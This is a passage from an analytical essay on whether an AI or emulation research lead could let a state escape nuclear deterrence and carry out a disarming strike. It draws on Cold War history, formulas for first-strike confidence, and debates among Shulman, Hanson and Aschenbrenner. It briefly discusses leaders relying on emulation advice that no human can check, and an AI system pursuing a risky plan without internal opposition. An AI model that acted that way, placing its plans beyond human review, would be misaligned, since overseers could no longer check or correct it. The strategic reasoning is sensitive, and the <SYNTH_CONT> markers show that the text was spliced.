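Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme response that missile defences could not stop. A weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a large stockpile of nuclear weapons hidden in a remote part of its own territory. But forecasts of nuclear winter depend mostly on smoke from burning cities. Explosions in a desert or on tundra would produce far less smoke, so a rival might not take the threat seriously.

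Bombs designed to spread fallout are more plausible. A cobalt bomb produces cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about five years, so people could not simply wait indoors until it decayed. Pimpale thinks such bombs might kill between tens of thousands and millions of people in the leading country, depending on how many exploded and how well the country had prepared.

To deter anyone, the threatened state would have to reveal that it had the bombs, and the leading state could then strengthen its food supplies and shelters. The bombs would also be large and fixed in place, so a first strike might destroy them. People living near them would object, as would uninvolved neighbouring countries. A government would probably choose this only after its other options had failed.

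### Open and secret build-ups

The attacker can build openly or in secret. Pimpale thinks an open build-up might persuade the rival to yield without a war, and would not collapse if a spy exposed it. But the rival would have years to respond. A secret build-up denies the rival that time and allows deceptions such as disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a space data centre, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. However, a secret build-up could fail completely if it were discovered.

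A surprise attack depends on catching the rival's forces in port and in garrison, but thousands of orbiting interceptors are impossible to hide. An attacker that spent three years launching them could hardly expect to find its rival's forces still there. It could say that the interceptors were purely defensive, but the rival might respond anyway, as the Soviet Union did when it greatly expanded its arsenal in response to American work on missile defence.

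A visible build-up might even provoke an attack on the state behind it. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first, possibly on incomplete information, if it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Software is much easier to hide. Winter-Levy pointed out that if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, its rivals might never find out. The satellites that already photograph missile garrisons would look the same even if new software made it possible to predict where the launchers go.

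The start of a research lead may be equally hard to detect. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts superintelligent AI with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American aircraft detected by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. There is no comparable way to detect software. Emulations might be a little easier to notice because they would probably need large computing centres, but Brundage notes that knowing where the computers are does not reveal what they are doing.

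However, secret software cannot detect a submarine by sound if no hydrophone has picked it up, and it cannot intercept a missile. The attacker might get around these limits by repurposing existing hardware. Pimpale gives the example of a secret way to turn Starlink communication satellites into a radar network.

### When a window opens

Winter-Levy described the race as a comparison of two speeds: how fast progress in AI becomes a military advantage, and how fast other states adapt. If the first is faster, the slower state has a *window of vulnerability*, a period in which its forces are exposed. Counting from the day the attacker starts work:

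*length of window = time until the rival notices + time it needs to respond − time the attacker needs to build*

A negative result means that no window opens. These cases use invented figures:

| Attacker's project | Time to build | Rival notices after | Rival needs | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet of interceptors | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years | None |
| Software for existing sensors | 6 months | 2 years | 3 months | 21 months |
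| The same software, with a spy on the team | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months | None |

In the second case, the rival is vulnerable for 21 months even though it could respond in three, because it does not know it has to. Good intelligence about the attacker could therefore protect a state better than faster factories. A state that cannot get such intelligence can take precautions at irregular intervals, without waiting for evidence of a threat.

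During the Cold War, the United States could follow many Soviet missile submarines for years before Soviet spies discovered the tracking. Soviet silos also became more vulnerable as American missiles grew more accurate. According to Pimpale, a secret US government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

The Soviet Union slowly adapted by making its submarines harder to follow, putting missiles on mobile launchers and setting up Perimeter. It had time to do this partly because the two weaknesses did not give the United States the ability to carry out a disarming strike. The United States would have had to exploit both on the same day, and success would have depended on assumptions that its own planners considered generous.

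An attacker gains little from a period when only submarines or only silos are vulnerable, because the other force can still retaliate. If each force were vulnerable for three years in every ten, at unrelated times, both would be vulnerable at once only 9 per cent of the time. A research lead makes an overlap more likely, because the same group of emulations could work on every problem at once and the attacker could wait until all of them were solved.

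A window for a disarming strike is therefore most likely to open if the decisive advance is in software, or in hardware that the attacker has already deployed for another purpose. The rival must fail to notice the advance, or be too slow or too poor to respond. The advance must also expose all the rival's forces at once, or leave it so few weapons that the attacker's existing defences could stop them. Finally, the rival must not already be taking cheap precautions that would close the window even if it didn't know one had opened.

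That last condition depends more on peacetime habits than on technology. China, for example, stores most of its land-based warheads away from their launchers.

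## Whether a leader who had the means would attack

Even if a window of vulnerability opens and the attacker's engineers believe their systems would work, a leader still has to order the attack. A leader who attacks and turns out to be wrong may lose the country, which is far worse than the opportunity they might miss by holding back.

### The confidence an attacker needs

Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds, meaning that any retaliation stays within what the leader would accept. Let *G* be the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure, both compared with continued peace. If waiting would preserve the peace, attacking is better only if:

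*p × G > (1 − p) × L*

This is the same as requiring *p* to exceed *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*), so the leader needs more confidence as the loss grows.

| Loss from failure, compared with the gain from success | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

*G* and *L* measure how much the leader cares about each outcome, not the amount of territory or money involved. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that people are wary of betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will rarely risk all its territory to gain another 10 per cent. For most governments, *L* would therefore be many times *G*. *G* is smaller still if the leader could get most of the same benefits through threats alone.

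But waiting may not preserve the peace. If the leader sees a chance *q* that the rival will strike first, and *D* is the loss if it does, waiting costs *q* × *D* on average. The confidence needed for an attack then falls to (*L* − *q* × *D*) ÷ (*L* + *G*). These figures assume that *L* is 99 times *G*:

| Chance that the rival strikes first | Confidence needed if its strike would be as bad as a failed attack | Confidence needed if its strike would be three times as bad |
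|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 94% | 84% |
| 10% | 89% | 69% |
| 20% | 79% | 40% |

The last column is realistic for an attacker whose strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons even if it missed some. A leader in that position who was frightened enough might order an attack that would probably fail.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, analysed the same choice from the other direction. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. He called this threshold the *critical risk*:

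*critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck first)*

Suppose a leader values peace at 0, striking first at −20 and being struck first at −100. The critical risk, meaning the chance of being struck first above which the leader does better to attack, is then 20 per cent. If better weapons and defences improve the outcome of striking first to −5, the critical risk falls to 5 per cent. A false alarm that the leader would once have ignored might then start a war.

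Ellsberg used this to criticise a proposal to put unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would have added little to deterrence, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them. But they would have made an American first strike more damaging, so a weaker fear of being attacked would have been enough to make either side prefer to strike first. Radar satellites that could find mobile launchers might have a similar effect if the rival could shoot the satellites down at the start of a war. Ellsberg considered submarines and hardened missiles safer because they protect a country's ability to retaliate without greatly improving its ability to strike first.

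Two opponents' fears of attack can also reinforce each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether two rational opponents could each become more likely to attack because each fears what the other fears. For illustration, suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If each side instead adds nine tenths of a point, they settle at 20 per cent.

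A research lead could make a state more or less patient, depending on how long the state expects the lead to last. If the lead is growing, the state can wait for a better chance to attack. If the rival is about to catch up, the state may be tempted by preventive war, attacking now because the rival will be more dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, aims to forestall a strike that seems imminent.

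### An attack nobody can rehearse

A government can test its missiles over the ocean and practise finding its own submarines, but it cannot rehearse the whole attack against the enemy it means to disarm. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy treated this as a major obstacle. Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not be sure enough to order an attack that nobody could have tried beforehand.

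Lalwani also questioned whether such certainty is possible, because it would require equal certainty that no countermeasure had fooled the system. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could make military deception more effective and, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks it might act as a "fog of war machine". A state with a large research lead would be better at detecting deception than its rival was at designing it, but it still could not know how many deceptions it had missed.

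The problem is older than AI. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many Americans feared that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy most American land-based missiles. Bunn and Tsipis argued in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Scientific American) that these fears were exaggerated because so much about such an attack was uncertain. Missiles have become far more accurate since then, but nobody has launched hundreds of them in a nuclear attack.

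The leader would also depend on advice that no human staff could fully check. In the earlier example, 10,000 emulations working round the clock produce 44,000 researcher-years of work a year. A hundred human reviewers could examine about 0.25% of it, even if they read as fast as the emulations wrote. Emulations could summarise their work, but the leader would then have to trust the summaries.

Having copies check each other's work helps less than using reviewers with independent judgement, because copies can make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all attack plans would work, and a reviewer approves 99 per cent of the good plans and 5 per cent of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 95 per cent chance of working. If a second, independent reviewer also approves it, the chance rises to 99.7 per cent. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes all the same mistakes, the chance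 stays at 95 per cent.

A leader might still trust an emulation more readily than other AI. A president could question the emulation of a familiar adviser just as they would question the adviser. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons why governments are unlikely to let machines make nuclear decisions: enemies can manipulate AI systems, and there is little data to train them on. An emulation would have the training of the person it was copied from, but no human has experience of a disarming strike either.

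Winter-Levy expects political and institutional constraints to outlast many of the technical ones. Even after a sudden breakthrough, a state would have to test the new systems, revise its military doctrine and take thousands of preparatory steps without alarming its rival. Leaders also know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad losing a race for advanced AI would be. This probably makes them more cautious about attacking than a calculation of average outcomes would suggest.

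### What peacetime tracking could prove

A possible reply to Lalwani and Winter-Levy comes from the Cold War, when American submarines sometimes followed Soviet missile submarines for entire patrols. This tested American sensors and crews against the actual targets. A state with better technology could do this for years. It could also check its other tracking methods by predicting where each submarine was and comparing the predictions with sightings when the submarines returned to port.

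Collecting enough evidence this way would be slow. An attacker that followed 29 patrols in a row without losing contact could be 95 per cent confident of keeping it on at least nine patrols in ten. To be as confident for 99 patrols in 100, it would have to follow about 300 in a row. Against a fleet that makes ten patrols a year, the first test would take about three years and the second about 30, by which time the rival would probably have new submarines.

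However, the attacker does not need to know where every submarine is at all times, because it can choose when to strike. If it could follow each of five boats 80 per cent of the time, and its chances of following each were independent, it would have contact with all five on about a third of days. It would then only need to be sure that its five contacts that day were the right ones. An attack submarine close behind each target would be much better evidence of this than a simulation. A leader in a crisis would be less able to wait for such a day.

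Peacetime tracking also cannot reveal what a rival is saving for war, such as unused decoys or a quieter way of running its submarines. The attacker could partly make up for this by hunting its own submarines while its best captains tried everything they could think of to avoid detection. If its own boats were quieter than the rival's, regularly finding them would be reassuring.

The other parts of the attack would still be harder to test. Suppose tracking raised the leader's confidence in sinking the submarines to 99 per cent, but the plan also relied on a missile defence with an 80 per cent chance of stopping the surviving missiles. Confidence in the whole plan could not exceed 80 per cent.

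### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although some influential people wanted it to. According to Dialogue Review, the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive war, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann.

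Preventive war had more support inside the U.S. government than public policy suggested. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In 1947, a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this change. They sent him the report with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, noting that the decision was political and his to make.

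The best-known public appeals came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, said he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The head of the air force removed Anderson from his post.

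President Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman's recollections project later ideas about deterrence onto the late 1940s, when military planners were mainly thinking about how to win a war. Documents from the time are better evidence of why the government did not attack.

Early in the Cold War, a US atomic attack on the Soviet Union did not look likely to succeed. In 1949, the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, concluded that bombing alone would not force Moscow to surrender and that Soviet troops could still take over most or all of Europe and Asia.

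By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Time's *Background For War* (1950) pointed out that Anderson could hope to destroy the factories but not the finished weapons, which the Soviet government would have hidden. Time guessed that there were between 10 and 60 of these weapons. It added that western Europe would be worth more to the Soviet Union than all the targets the United States could destroy with atomic bombs.

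*NSC 68* also objected on moral and political grounds. It predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive", and that even a victorious United States would find it hard to create a satisfactory international order afterwards. But it made an exception for an attack that was demonstrably a response to a Soviet blow already on its way or about to land. In the terms used above, it rejected preventive war but allowed a pre-emptive attack if *q* was high enough.

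This history is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears. The United States had the only nuclear weapons, but it had few at first and could not have disarmed the Soviet army. That army threatened Europe much as a second-strike force threatens an attacker's cities. A leader who cared only about winning might also have decided not to attack, so the case cannot show what Truman would have done with a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union.

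On the other hand, the Soviet Union could not have retaliated against American cities with nuclear weapons before 1949. American leaders held back even though the United States itself had much less to lose than any nuclear attacker would today. A research lead might remove the military objections of 1950, but the attacker would still face the problem of governing a hostile world after a surprise attack. The moral objections would be weaker if the attack killed few people, or if the attacker's government did not have to answer to its public.

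### Harm from a successful attack

Even an attack that prevented all retaliation could harm the attacker. Let *S* be this self-inflicted loss, which occurs whether or not the attack succeeds. If the rival would otherwise keep the peace, a leader needs confidence in success of (*L* + *S*) ÷ (*L* + *G*). If *L* is 99 times *G*, a self-inflicted loss half as large as the gain raises the required confidence from 99 to 99.5 per cent. If the self-inflicted loss is as large as the gain, even certain success does not justify an attack.

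Fallout would do most of its harm in the target country and its neighbours, because the heaviest particles come down first. Winds could carry fallout from ground-level explosions at China's silo fields towards Korea and Japan, where the United States has allies and troops. Smaller, more accurate warheads would avoid much of this fallout.

The climate effects are harder to predict. Silo fields are remote, but many ports, airfields and command centres are in or near cities. If enough of them burned, smoke high in the atmosphere could reduce harvests for years, including in the attacker's country. Retaliation by a few surviving weapons would add more smoke. The attacker cannot test its forecasts of these effects on a realistic scale, so a cautious leader would have to allow for *S* being very large.

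Pimpale argues that accurate, low-yield weapons would also weaken the *nuclear taboo*, the moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons, by lowering the death toll to that of wars nations are willing to start. But a state that broke the taboo, which dates from 1945, might lose its allies and give every other country a strong reason to arm against it.

### Shulman's two powers

The calculation could change if most of the attacking state's inhabitants were emulations. Shulman used the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He wrote that such a society might be much more willing to risk massive casualties.

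His example is a contest between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. This would be a disaster for the individuals, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. Shulman argued that it would be no worse for the superorganisms than the deletion and replacement they go through every day, because they could quickly replace the lost members on new hardware built from "the spoils of war".

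In this example success is certain, so the societies differ only in how they value the self-inflicted loss, *S*. For the self-concerned individuals *S* exceeds any likely gain, while for the superorganisms it is roughly the cost of replacing the computers.

Shulman gave several reasons why emulations might accept deletion. Some philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not remaining the same individual. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. An emulation with a copy saved the night before might therefore regard its deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

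Other emulations might believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on her projects. Those selecting people to emulate could favour people with such views, and training could strengthen those views.

How quickly a country could recover from its losses depends on how fast its economy grows. Recovering from a 90 per cent loss takes tenfold growth, or about 3.3 doublings. An economy that doubled every four weeks would need about three months, while one that doubled every 20 years, which is fast for a rich country today, would need 66 years. These times are optimistic, because retaliation would also destroy much of the industry that makes rapid growth possible.

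### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman cites, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are an easy way to achieve it. In nature and in human organisations, small groups such as teams tend to share values much more strongly than large ones such as nations.

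Shared values would also be hard to maintain without making emulations less productive. Hanson doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it and copied unchanged into every part. Emulations that learned different jobs would develop different outlooks, and there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind. A state could prevent this divergence by constantly replacing its workers with fresh copies of a single emulation, but it would then innovate less. The emulation that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

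Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the same benefits through property, contracts and trade. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Copies might accept these terms peacefully without being greatly devoted to a superorganism. They would still be unlikely to regard the death of 90 per cent of their society as routine, because their agreement to end when their money ran out would not cover dying in a nuclear war.

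If Hanson is right about innovation, the societies most willing to suffer retaliation would be less likely to gain a large research lead. A state that wanted the best weapons would need many different minds, and those minds would have more reason to object to an attack.

His criticism is less reassuring about the leaders who would order an attack. Hanson expects copies of the same highly trained worker to agree on values more easily, and a small group of leaders and officers could all be such copies. They could start a war on behalf of a society that did not share their indifference to death. Dialogue Review similarly argues that a single coherent AI system, unlike a human government, would not have to worry about factions on its own side opposing a risky plan.

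### What an emulated society could still lose

Shulman's example describes a society made up entirely of emulations, but the first state to gain a research lead from them might have 10,000 emulated scientists and hundreds of millions of living citizens, who have no backups. Retaliation against its cities would be as terrible as it would be now. The example would become relevant only much later, if emulations came to make up most of the population or if the rulers stopped caring about the living.

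Deterrence depends on how rulers value the losses, not on whether the emulations consent to them. Human rulers might treat emulations as equipment and ignore their deaths. Rulers who are themselves emulations could keep backups and so have little fear for their own lives. But heads of government already have deep bunkers, and most have still cared a great deal about losing their countries.

Backups of the emulations on buried hard drives might survive, but running them again would require computers, electricity, cooling and people or robots to make repairs. If retaliation destroyed 90 per cent of the computers, the state could run only a tenth as many emulations at the same speed until it built more computers. Few factories make advanced chips, and they are very hard to replace.

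It is also unclear what the winner could seize to help it rebuild. Shulman assumed that the first strike would completely destroy the other power, which would leave land and raw materials but few working factories. A disarming strike that spared the rival's industry would leave more to take, but the winner would have to occupy the country while recovering from the retaliation. Any other nuclear power might also take advantage of the winner's weakness, a danger missing from an analysis of only two powers.

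Finally, the victim can aim at whatever the attacker values most. If the attacker doesn't mind losing copies, the victim can threaten its computing centres, chip factories and power stations. These are harder to hide than hard drives, and most can be destroyed with one warhead each. If the attacker had no missile defence, 90 surviving warheads would be more than enough to cover 50 large computing centres.

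The attacker could respond by spreading its computers over many small sites. If it had 1,000 sites of equal capacity and its defences let only nine warheads through, direct hits would destroy less than 1 per cent of its computing power. The victim would then need many more surviving weapons, or would have to target the power grid and chip factories that all the sites relied on. An emulated society might therefore be harder to deter with a handful of weapons, but it would still have things that nuclear weapons could destroy.

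## Whether nuclear deterrence caps what a technological lead can achieve

Writers disagree about whether nuclear deterrence would still restrain a state with a very large research lead, and their positions come down to three claims:

1. Deterrence is a permanent ceiling. No lead, however large, can force a nuclear-armed rival to give up what it values most.
2. Deterrence is a ceiling only while the rival keeps adapting its forces.
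3. Deterrence is no ceiling once the lead is large enough, because the leader can then disarm the rival whatever the rival does.

A rival that stopped improving its forces would be protected only if nuclear deterrence permanently limited what a technological lead can achieve. If a large enough lead can overcome deterrence, even a rival that did everything possible would end up defenceless.

### Resolve and the case for a permanent ceiling

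In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy summarised an idea from the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Once two states can both retaliate, who prevails in a dispute depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy called this a "balance of nerves". Governments care most about their territory and their own survival, so threatening those is most dangerous.

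Suppose a state that holds firm in a dispute either wins, gaining *v*, or ends up in a nuclear war, losing *w*, both compared with giving way. Holding firm is worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below *v* ÷ (*v* + *w*).

Suppose the leading state wants to replace its rival's government but fears nuclear war 99 times as much as it wants this. It will accept up to a 1 per cent chance of war. If the rival's rulers fear war only twice as much as losing power, they will accept up to a 33 per cent chance. They should therefore win the dispute, even if their economy and army are much smaller.

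A state with a research lead could change the result of a dispute well before it could disarm its rival, because better strikes and defences would reduce the losses it expects in a war. The table is based on the assumption that the rival accepts a 1 per cent risk over a minor matter and a 33 per cent risk over its survival.

| Leader's loss in a nuclear war, compared with its gain from winning the dispute | Risk the leader accepts | Who should win a minor dispute | Who should win a dispute over the rival's survival |
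|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times as large | 1% | Neither has an advantage | Rival |
| 10 times as large | 9% | Leader | Rival |
| Equal | 50% | Leader | Leader |

Governments do not actually calculate like this, and each can only guess at the other's limit. But if the reasoning is roughly right, resolve and military strength are linked. A state with a growing lead would win minor disputes first and vital ones much later, if ever.

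Winter-Levy's evidence that nuclear deterrence caps what a technological lead can achieve comes from very unequal rivalries. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters Russia cares about. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but have failed to make it do what they want. Economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

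North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear weapons protecting a weaker country. It resisted American pressure for decades before it had them, partly because its artillery can hit Seoul and China supports it. Russia is a better example, but its nuclear arsenal is as large as the American one, so its case doesn't show how well a few dozen weapons would protect a country.

Schelling and Jervis's idea applies as long as both sides can retaliate, but it gives no reason to think they always will be able to. The ceiling would be permanent only if something guaranteed their ability to retaliate. Geist, the RAND researcher, thinks some of the problems an attacker has to solve may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy was unsure about going that far.

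Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because the attacker has to find and destroy all of the defender's nuclear forces at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure. But they do not claim that deterrence will always limit what a technological lead can achieve, and they accept that AI might improve from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said this "could really change the calculus", and both want governments to prepare for it even if they think it unlikely.

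### Why the ceiling may need upkeep

Lieber and Press define stalemate as a condition in which neither side in a nuclear war can win or escape destruction. In a 2021 essay about their book, they write that stalemate is hard to create and possible to lose. Even with excellent scientists and engineers, the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to build a force that could reliably retaliate against the United States.

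They argue more broadly that nuclear states have never treated stalemate as permanent. If a secure arsenal made a country safe for good, its government could leave the arms race, let its alliances shrink and worry less about rising powers. None has done so. Governments keep spending because they fear that an enemy will find a way to neutralise their weapons, and because they sometimes hope to escape stalemate themselves.

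This is good evidence of what governments fear but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, as Craig and Amadae's objection to the book suggests.

The pace of past change is a better reason to think that deterrence will cap a technological lead only if states keep adapting their forces. Thermonuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and multiple-warhead missiles all made arsenals more dangerous, but they arrived over about two decades, so rivals had time to respond to each one. Deterrence lasted partly because neither side gained a large lead too quickly for the other to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered missile submarines, it might have been able to destroy the Soviet nuclear force on the ground.

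On this view, deterrence mainly delays the effects of a rival's technological lead. Suppose a state needs five years to develop each new way of protecting its weapons, and each one works for ten years before the rival can overcome it. The weapons are always protected. If faster research lets the rival overcome each new protection in two years, the weapons are exposed for three years out of every five, even though the state develops protections as quickly as before.

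The value of this time depends on what the state can do with it. China has a large AI industry and could use a few years of safety to narrow the gap. A nuclear state with no comparable industry could only keep doing what it already knows how to do, so it would fall further behind and might eventually become vulnerable.

Even a state far behind in research has some hope of keeping up, by using low-tech protections or stealing the leader's technology. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that states might restore deterrence with the same technologies that threaten it, but says it is not yet clear how.

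The weakness of the view that deterrence will eventually fail is that it sets no deadline, so no number of peaceful years can prove it wrong. A better test would be whether attackers are overcoming new protections faster than before. There is little sign of this yet, since mobile launchers and quiet submarines have protected nuclear weapons for decades.

### Why a large enough lead might break the ceiling

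The best-known argument that deterrence would fail is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expects that whoever develops superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best human experts) will soon have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, who could do a century of military research in under ten years.

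Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

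The essay then applies this to nuclear forces. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the rival's territory to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Aschenbrenner also expects inventions that nobody can describe yet, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance.

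The Gulf War is a poor guide to a disarming first strike. The coalition destroyed about 97 tanks for every one it lost. If an attack on 300 nuclear warheads achieved the same ratio, about three would still explode on the attacker's territory. The part of the war most like a disarming strike was the hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles, which the coalition had great trouble finding.

Aschenbrenner's missile defence example has a similar problem. The essay cites Israel's reported interception of 99 per cent of some 300 Iranian missiles in April 2024, but the defenders appear to have stopped a much smaller share of the ballistic missiles.

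Sabotage drones are harder to dismiss because they would only have to jam a door or cut a cable, not break open a silo or catch a moving launcher. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers drones that use small explosions to block launch mechanisms, but doubts that they could disable a whole arsenal. Dozens of warheads might still work, and the victim would probably fire them.

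Large numbers of drones would also have to stay hidden, perhaps for months. If a maintenance crew found one inside a silo, the victim could search all the other silos. Submarines would be harder to sabotage. A drone could get aboard in port, but it would then have to survive a long patrol in a sealed hull full of sailors and activate at the same moment as the other drones.

Aschenbrenner's best argument is that accelerated research could produce military technologies nobody has foreseen, so it does not depend on any of these devices. Someone who listed the obstacles to military superiority in 1900 would not have thought of nuclear weapons, radar or satellites. If research compressed a century of progress into a few years, a similar list made today might be just as incomplete. Sceptics can show that each known method has limits, but they cannot assess methods that nobody has invented.

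The 20th century also produced inventions that made nuclear arsenals easier to hide and harder to destroy, such as nuclear-powered submarines and solid-fuel missiles that a truck can carry. Future inventions will not necessarily help the attacker. They are more likely to do so if only the attacker has them, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the lead.

Aschenbrenner is not confident that the lead would be large. In his essay, he warns that China could build enough computing power to compete and, with security as it was in 2024, could easily steal the American laboratories' most important discoveries. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds the essay's accounts of computing and energy more convincing than its accounts of political coalitions. A disarming strike would depend heavily on political decisions in both the leading state and the victim.

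The argument applies only partly to emulations, because Aschenbrenner assumes that each researcher is much smarter than any human. Emulated scientists could plausibly do decades' worth of ordinary weapons research in a short time, but there is less reason to expect them to produce the unknown inventions the argument relies on.

Even a state that overcame nuclear deterrence might not be able to impose its will. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology than its enemies and lost after years of fighting. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state achieve its aims while losing almost nothing. A government with only a decisive advantage might decide that an attack was not worth the lost trade, the occupation or the danger to a few of its cities.

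### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib argue that the common description of the AI race as a contest to rule the world is wrong whether or not nuclear deterrence survives. If it survives, the winner will still be unable to dictate to states that can destroy its cities. If AI threatens deterrence, the race endangers everyone, whoever wins. States would take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, for example by building automatic retaliation systems. If those measures failed, the winner could demand tribute or seize territory, and nuclear weapons would no longer discourage wars between great powers.

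They do not say which is more likely. They think Aschenbrenner could be right, but they warn that people often underestimate how much AI could change or wrongly assume that it could do anything.

The dilemma gives governments good reason to doubt that winning the race would make them safe. It is less persuasive to a government that wants dominance and thinks it could survive the dangerous period, because its goal is to leave its rival without a deterrent.

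The two possibilities also overlap. Deterrence could remain strong enough to protect a country's cities but become too weak to protect its allies. North Korea's deterrent could fail while Russia's held. Governments would probably not know how strong deterrence still was, because the relevant programmes would be secret and the weapons untested. The risky measures that Goldstein and Salib fear could therefore begin while deterrence was still intact.

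### What a lead could win beneath the ceiling

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military superiority. With *subnuclear dominance*, a state can subdue its rivals in many ways without affecting their nuclear deterrents. With a *strategic monopoly*, it can neutralise the deterrents too. The paper's examples of weapons for subnuclear dominance include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. However, using the cyberweapon might provoke nuclear retaliation, because a government that lost its electricity, water and communications in one day could well consider it.

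Proxy wars are a more likely use of a technological lead. American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine mattered too little to the United States for a nuclear threat to be believable. Goldstein and Salib write that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in such wars, so the side with better conventional forces can expect to win. A state with a large lead could therefore start more proxy wars. If China had that lead, the United States could still protect its own territory but probably couldn't stop China from expanding in the South China Sea.

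The rule Goldstein and Salib describe is not firm. Vladimir Putin made veiled nuclear threats at the start of the invasion of Ukraine to deter other countries from interfering. The leading state could not be sure that a rival would accept defeat in a nearby war just because the fighting was outside its borders.

Strategists call the general problem the *stability-instability paradox*. The more confident two states are that neither will use nuclear weapons, the freer each may feel to fight in other ways. During the Cold War, Americans worried that the Soviet Union might invade western Europe if it did not fear American nuclear weapons. Austin Long, one of the two scholars who compiled the evidence on Soviet submarines, discussed the paradox on a Cato Institute panel. He said the ideal was "optimum instability", in which the adversary is uneasy enough to avoid starting a crisis but not so frightened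 that it would fire early in one.

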